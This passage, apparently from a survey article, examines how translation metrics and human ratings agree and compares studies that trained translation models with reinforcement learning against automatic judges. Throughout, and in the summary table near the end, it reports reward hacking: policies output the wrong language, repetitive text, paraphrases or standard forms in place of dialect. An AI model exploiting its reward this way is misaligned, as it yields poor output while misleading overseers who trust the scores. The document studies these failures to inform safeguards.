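A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen documents as being in the wrong language, nine of them mistakenly because it confused Indonesian with Malay. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Comparing the top three candidates with each other, as in MBR, only reduced the total to 87, because candidates in the same wrong language resemble each other. No training had encouraged these outputs, which resulted from combining a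 mixed pool of candidates with a metric that ignores the target language.

The team then subtracted a penalty of up to three standard deviations from the score of any candidate that appeared to be in the wrong language. The number of wrong-language outputs fell to zero with almost no loss on MetricX, since the correct translations had scored nearly as well.

The final method relied mainly on MetricX, which Google had used as one of the rewards in training TranslateGemma. The method may therefore have favored TranslateGemma, which would be another kind of interference. TranslateGemma supplied 809 of the selected documents, more than any other model, although it had one attempt at each document and GPT-5.5 had up to five. TranslateGemma is also a strong translator, so some of those choices were surely right.

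The selected translations were an ordinary entry at WMT26. Human evaluators rated them as highly as the strongest systems where the method had chosen a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but up to 17 ESA points lower where it had chosen another model's translation.

### How closely metrics agree with people

WMT measures agreement between metrics and human ratings at two levels. For whole systems, Lavie and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). For individual segments, they took every pair of translations of the same source and counted how often the metric and the human raters agreed on which was better or that the two tied. Learned metrics give decimal scores that almost never tie exactly, so a method called tie calibration finds a threshold for each metric and treats smaller differences as ties.

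System-level and segment-level evaluations can favor different metrics. In 2025, language-model judges led at the system level, while chrF was among the leaders at the segment level. Errors on single segments largely cancel when scores are averaged over a whole test set. GRPO works at the segment level but, unlike the WMT measure, has no threshold for treating close scores as ties. If a metric scores two equally good translations 0.81 and 0.80, the WMT measure with a threshold of 0.02 counts them as tied and gives the metric full credit, while GRPO would reinforce the first and discourage the second.

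Kanojia and colleagues checked three QE metrics against the WMT25 ratings in seven language pairs:

| Metric | Correlation with people on the best translations | Kendall's tau for system rankings | Accuracy on segment pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.495 | 0.29 | 58.3 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.071 | 0.17 | 56.6 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.166 | 0.12 | 55.9 |

The first column covers the 1,409 translations that people rated best for their source. Their average rating is 94 out of 100. The researchers conclude that CometKiwi and xCOMET fail among good candidates, which is where selection takes place. The same problem would arise late in training, when most of a policy's candidates are good.

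But the column compares translations of different sources in different languages, and the language pairs alone could produce much of the contrast. Icelandic and Estonian had the lowest human scores and the worst MetricX scores, while Estonian had the highest average CometKiwi score. These differences between languages are weak evidence of whether a metric can pick the better of two translations of one sentence. On segment pairs, the measure closest to what GRPO needs, the three metrics are within 2.4 percentage points of each other, and none is much better than chance.

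Metrics also disagree with each other more than their similarity suggests. Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems' translations of each paragraph into ten equal bands under each of the five AutoRank metrics. For 24 per cent of the translations, two metrics gave placements at least six bands apart. The disagreements followed no consistent pattern that would identify one metric as the source.

### How far people agree with each other

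Human raters are a noisy standard too. At WMT25, all the annotators for a language pair rated one shared set of translations, which allowed the organisers to correlate their scores:

| Translation from English into | Annotators | Correlation between annotators | Seconds per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 40 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 97 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 23 |
| Russian | 6 | 0.36 | 68 |
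| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 89 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 96 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 57 |

The time people spent rating did not predict how well their ratings agreed with the judge's scores. The spread of translation quality probably did, because correlations run high when some translations are excellent and others nearly worthless, as in Arabic. For Chinese, every system that people rated averaged between 70 and 89, so quality varied less. For Maasai, even the human translation averaged only 9.6 out of 100, so either almost all the translations or the ratings themselves were unusable.

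For Czech to German and English to Czech, a single annotator did all the annotation, so there is no figure for agreement between annotators. If that person consistently preferred a certain style, the preference would look the same in the ratings as a real difference in quality.

Systems with different official ranks can also have very similar average scores. From English to Chinese, Algharb alone ranks first with 88.4, and Shy-hunyuan-MT follows with 88.2. The ranking depends on a statistical test of paired scores, so even a small gap in the averages can count as significant.

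A researcher with experience of human translation re-examined the Serbian ratings and found serious problems. Annotators had left non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. Some had penalised text only for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, giving such segments scores from 10 to 90. The researcher then re-rated nine versions of 40 documents, so these new results also depend on one person's judgement. Gemini, GPT-4.1, Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translation stayed near the top, but Claude 4 and a commercial service looked overrated. GemTrans, one of the systems trained by reinforcement learning, had the largest share of words in passages that the researcher judged exceptionally idiomatic, at 5.7 per cent against 4.2 per cent for the human translator. It also had errors in 9.6 per cent of its words, and an overall score would not show this combination of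 strengths and errors.

Having the same rater assess every version removes differences in strictness between raters, but that rater can still be inconsistent. In the shipping example from Kovacs and colleagues, two translations describe the status of an order. The rater gave no penalty for "was not ready yet" in one, but marked "is not yet ready" as a major accuracy error in the other, which a different method had selected.

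Professional human translations are not a reliable upper limit on quality either. They reached the top group in only six of the 15 WMT25 language pairs that had them. In the study by Kovacs and colleagues, raters scored Gemini's greedy output better than the human references in all six directions. Once a policy translates better than its references, a reward that measures similarity to them would pull it towards worse translations.

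## Which judges held up across language pairs

Most claims that one judge resists exploitation better than another come from ablations, in which researchers train the same policy several times and change only the reward. If anything else changes too, the result may have little to do with the judge.

### What has to stay the same

The same judge can look like the most or the least robust of those tested, depending on the starting model. He and colleagues trained two policies, NLLB and LLaMA-2, against the same three QE judges. On the low-resource pairs, without their penalty, NLLB got its highest BLEURT score when trained against COMET-QE-MQM, while LLaMA-2 got its lowest with that judge.

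The runs also need the same data and number of steps. Quality often rises before it falls, so a judge can look robust only because training stopped early. The policy samples its candidates, so two runs with the same judge can end differently if their random seeds differ. A gap between two judges is weak evidence that one is better if two runs with the same judge differ by as much.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is about reasoning in Greek, describes a design in which four runs share data, steps, seed and hardware and differ only in the reward. One run draws its rewards at random, so any improvement there can't come from the judge. The reward must also withstand 28 attacks before training starts, including fluent Greek text that contains no calculations. Building these tests exposed three exploits in the draft reward.

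Finally, the evaluator should be unrelated to every judge in the comparison, because otherwise the run trained on the related judge has an advantage. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) used xCOMET as the reward and added a Gemini-based evaluator because other learned metrics might share xCOMET's bias. *PEGRL* (2026) used xCOMET and two language models as held-out judges, but notes that agreement among them does not fully rule out metric-specific effects. The choice of evaluator can also change which model scores higher. For translation into English, Yang and colleagues found that a rival model, SeedX-PPO, generally led on BLEURT, while their own did as well or better with language-model judges.

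### What an average can hide

If nine language pairs gain 1 point and a tenth loses 8, the average still rises by 0.1, but readers who rely on the tenth get much worse translations. *Mending the Holes* reports a milder case, in which Qwen3-8B gained half a point of spBLEU on average but lost 0.6 when translating into English.

A one-point difference in score does not mean the same change in quality in every language. One large gain from a very low starting score can also raise the average even when most languages barely change. Reporting each language pair separately avoids both problems, and the number of pairs that got worse is a useful summary.

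### One reward in thirteen languages

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used GRPO to train NLLB-200 models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters to translate from English into 13 languages. They sampled 12 candidates per source. The reward was the average of two scores that need no human translation: CometKiwi's score and the similarity between source and translation according to LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from many languages as vectors.

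They trained no policy on LaBSE or CometKiwi alone, so the study can't show which is the safer reward. Instead, they compared the judges before training with a measure they call reward discriminability. For 50 sentences per language, they took six versions of the translation: the human one, four increasingly damaged ones, and nonsense. With $k$ as a version's rank, from 1 for the best to 6 for the worst, and $r_k$ as its score, discriminability is

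$$D=-\mathrm{Corr}(r_k,\,k)$$

A judge whose scores fall in equal steps from best to worst gets 1. The paper leaves out the minus sign, so its figures are negative.

| Language | Starting chrF++ (1.3B) | Gain, 600M | Gain, 1.3B | $D$, LaBSE | $D$, CometKiwi | $D$, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 14.5 | +3.94 | +5.03 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Simplified Chinese | 21.8 | +1.73 | +1.12 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
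| Yoruba | 24.5 | +0.93 | +0.12 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Japanese | 25.5 | +0.49 | +0.54 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Tibetan | 26.5 | +3.01 | +1.33 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Belarusian | 40.6 | +0.36 | +0.14 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Polish | 47.2 | +0.41 | +0.70 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Bengali | 47.8 | +1.98 | +1.13 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Basque | 49.9 | +2.44 | +2.57 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 54.4 | +0.08 | +0.68 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
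| Czech | 55.2 | +0.50 | +1.29 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Turkish | 56.1 | +0.91 | +1.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Swahili | 59.0 | +1.94 | +2.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

(The paper has two conflicting sets of results for the smaller model. These are from its appendix.)

Scores on chrF++, which was not part of the reward, rose for every language. CometKiwi's scores barely distinguished good Tibetan translations from bad ones, yet combining them with LaBSE's worked almost as well as using LaBSE alone. CometKiwi's scores probably varied little across the Tibetan translations, so the ranking would have depended mostly on LaBSE.

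Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that gains were largest where the starting model was weakest and discriminability highest. For the larger model, the rank correlation between starting score and gain is +0.28, so stronger starting points gained slightly more. The correlation rises to +0.67 without Traditional Chinese, which they treat separately because NLLB confuses it with Simplified Chinese. The same calculation for the smaller model gives −0.29 with Traditional Chinese and −0.10 without it, so there may be no stable relation between the two.

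Discriminability is no better a predictor of the gains. Its rank correlation with them is −0.16 for the larger model and −0.57 for the smaller one, so languages where the reward separated the versions better tended, if anything, to gain less.

The test may be too easy. Suppose a judge scores the six versions 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.20, for a discriminability of 0.92. If it swapped the top two scores, ranking a damaged translation above the human one, its discriminability would drop only to 0.90. GRPO often compares candidates that close in quality. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues acknowledge that a test on the policy's own candidates would be stronger.

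The Tibetan results also depended heavily on when training stopped. In a longer run of 10,000 steps on news text, the best checkpoints still beat the starting models, but without early stopping chrF++ fell below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute this to the candidates' rewards becoming nearly equal, so that dividing by a tiny standard deviation turned small differences into large updates. But no advantage in a group of 12 can exceed about 3.3, no matter how small the standard deviation is. The remaining differences may have been mostly noise, or LaBSE may have overrated some kind of bad Tibetan. The paper includes no reward curve or sample outputs from the collapse, so we can't tell whether it was reward hacking or an unstable run.

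These results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues, whose NLLB policy of the same size collapsed when they trained it on QE rewards. But in their COMET-QE-DA run on low-resource pairs, translation from English into Ukrainian improved while the other three directions collapsed. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tested only translation out of English and, for seven languages, out of Spanish. They also trained a small set of added weights for each language and froze NLLB's own weights, which may have limited the damage.

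Bilingual annotators compared translations from the smaller model before and after training, with one annotator and 50 sentences for each of four languages. For Traditional Chinese, the annotator preferred the trained model 68 per cent of the time and the starting model 8 per cent. Turkish was an exact tie. The Polish and Bengali annotators preferred the starting model slightly more often, although Bengali had gained almost 2 points of chrF++. The samples are too small to show that Bengali got worse, and the statistical test could detect only a preference for the trained model.

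### Studies that changed the reward

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, compared four rewards for Tibetan–Chinese translation using the same model, data and settings. One reward component measured how close a translation's vector is to the reference's, and another checked that the output did not mix languages.

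| Reward | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.559 |
| Vector similarity and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, vector similarity and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and vector similarity | 0.231 |

Without the language check, the policy often mixed Tibetan with Chinese, and its score fell far below the starting point. The ranking of the other rewards is less certain. Zhang and colleagues evaluated them only on vector similarity, which favors a reward built on the same kind of score. This bias can't explain why adding vector similarity to BLEU lowered the result, but chance might, since the paper reports only one figure per reward.

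Guerrero Castelló (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Translation Performance for Spanish–Valencian through Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, adapted TranslateGemma-4B to Valencian, the variety of Catalan spoken around Valencia. After fine-tuning the model on 50,000 sentence pairs, she tried two rewards. One combined chrF with a classifier that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote the translation. The other combined chrF, COMET and a measure of vocabulary diversity, with a penalty for copying the source. She also counted how often the model chose Valencian forms over standard Eastern Catalan ones.

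| Training | chrF | COMET | Valencian forms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 0.906 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.2 | 0.934 | 41.0 |
| Then chrF and classifier | 81.7 | 0.926 | 15.9 |
| Then chrF, COMET and variety | 84.7 | 0.936 | 36.2 |

The classifier was trained only on Eastern Catalan, and Guerrero Castelló concludes that it penalised Valencian forms as unnatural. The policy began writing "seva" (his or her) where the fine-tuned model had correctly written "seua". COMET fell by less than 1 per cent, so a developer watching only that metric would have missed the change.

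The classifier run used 5,000 sentences and 100 steps, while the other used 10,000 sentences and 200 steps. Longer training can't explain the difference in lost Valencian forms, because the longer run lost fewer. Testing the classifier directly on pairs such as "seua" and "seva" would have strengthened the explanation.

An average can also mislead within a single language. Under the better reward, the overall share of Valencian forms fell by only 5 points, but use of the Valencian verb "vore" (to see), instead of the standard "veure", fell from 83 to 17 per cent. The study had no human ratings, so we don't know how speakers would have received either version.

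*Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör, 2026) combined BLEU and COMET with a reward for candidates that differ from one another. Early policies exploited the diversity reward by writing longer translations, which contain more distinct word pairs. A penalty on the logarithm of the length ratio fixed this. The penalty is the same whether a translation is twice or half as long as the reference.

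To isolate the effect of the diversity reward, the ablation replaced it with a constant zero and left the other weights unchanged. This is better than sharing its weight among the remaining rewards, which would change their balance. In German-to-English translation, the diversity reward lowered BLEU from 28.45 to 27.62 and hardly changed the learned metrics.

Three of their English→Turkish runs kept the diversity and length weights fixed and moved weight from BLEU to COMET:

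| BLEU weight | COMET weight | BLEU | COMET | CometKiwi | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 9.74 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.621 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.30 | 0.801 | 0.794 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.72 | 0.807 | 0.790 | 0.616 |

As COMET's weight grew, the COMET score rose while the score from CometKiwi, a related metric, fell. That could be an early sign of overoptimisation, but the differences are small and each row is a single run. One measure of vocabulary went from 1,035 to 182 and then to 1,083 across the three rows, which suggests that chance, or instability in the measure, has a large effect on the results.

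### The cases compared

| Study | Judge | Exploit or fault | How researchers noticed | Remedy | Language pairs | Did people rate the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Scalar: BLEURT | Same hotel review for many sources | Other metrics fell; repeated outputs | Token-level loss or second metric | English with German, Chinese, Finnish | No |
| He and colleagues | Scalar QE: COMET-QE, UniTE | Wrong language, wrong length | BLEURT fell; reading outputs | Language and length rules | English with Chinese, German; Ukrainian with English, Czech | Only with the rules, English↔Chinese |
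| *Mending the Holes* | Scalar QE: MetricX | Wrong language; added or missing content | Language detector; spBLEU; reading outputs | Language check and word alignment | 1,414 directions | Two directions |
| *RIVAL* | Preference-trained | Added content | GPT-4o's ratings; reading outputs | Retrained judge | Chinese↔English | Yes, but not by round |
| Yang and colleagues | Generative, one candidate at a time | Answers in English | Quality fell as reward neared its maximum | Groupwise judge | Chinese↔English; English into seven others | No |
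| Wang, Meng and Zhou | Generative: DeepSeek-V3 | Classical style, empty reasoning | COMETKiwi; reading outputs | Finer score scale; reward for reasoning | English→Chinese | Finished policy only |
| Ye and colleagues | Scalar: COMET or CometKiwi | Vague paraphrase, copying | BLEU fell | BLEU added to reward | German→English; Chinese↔English | Finished model only |
| Ichihara and colleagues | BLEURT plus readability | Easy text in the wrong language | BLEURT; language detector | Separate normalisation or language penalty | English→Chinese, Japanese | No |
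| Google's TranslateGemma | Five rewards | Wrong names; cause unknown | Human MQM | None reported | Ten rated pairs | Yes |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues | LaBSE plus CometKiwi | Late collapse; cause unknown | chrF++ fell | Early stopping | English into 13 languages | Four languages |
| Zhang and colleagues | BLEU plus vector similarity | Mixed languages | Similarity fell; mixed outputs | Language check | Tibetan–Chinese | No |
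| Guerrero Castelló | chrF plus naturalness classifier | Standard forms replaced dialect | Count of dialect forms | Different reward | Spanish→Valencian | No |

Text in the wrong language is the most common fault in the table, and it occurred with both scalar and generative judges. The policy usually drifted towards a language or variety with more data, such as English, Chinese or Eastern Catalan. Languages with a close, better-resourced relative are particularly at risk, because a judge may accept the relative's forms and an ordinary language detector may not tell the two apart.

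Translations that are the wrong length, or that add or omit content, also recur with both scalar and preference-trained judges. To defend against these faults, *Hy-MT2* (2026) first applies a rule-based filter. A language model then deducts points for errors such as added or omitted content, and gives zero to output in the wrong language. A separate penalty covers length.

Other faults depend on which texts the judge is given. BLEURT, which compares the output only with a reference, overrated text unrelated to the source, while QE judges, which compare it only with the source, overrated paraphrases in the source language. The risk also exists in well-resourced languages, but it is greater in low-resource ones, where the policy starts with more faulty outputs and the judge was trained on fewer rated translations.

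### Where studies disagree about a judge

BLEURT produced the most obvious collapse in the table, yet it worked well for Yang and colleagues, whose policy also translated from English into German and Chinese. It is unclear why the results differed, because the studies used different policies, training algorithms, data and evaluators. One plausible explanation is that a modern 7-billion-parameter model almost never translates a news sentence as a hotel review, so BLEURT has little chance to reward one. Training the same large model on the older study's data would test this.

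CometKiwi is another disputed case. Ye and colleagues report that a policy exploited it when it was the only reward, while Yang and colleagues found that using it as a reward improved translations in all three of their test groups. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-7B models and used GRPO or a variant of it. But Ye and colleagues inferred exploitation from a fall in BLEU, and Yang and colleagues inferred improvement from higher scores given by language models. A policy that paraphrases freely and accurately could produce both results. People would need to read translations from both policies to settle the question.

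Adding BLEU to the reward has also had mixed results. It seemed to help in Ye and colleagues' work on German, English and Chinese, but lowered scores in Zhang and colleagues' work on Tibetan. Zhang and colleagues' evaluator favoured vector similarity. Tibetan also has no standard way of splitting text into words, which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues give as a reason to distrust BLEU for that language. BLEU's value as a safeguard could therefore depend on the language, and in some languages it may be mostly noise.
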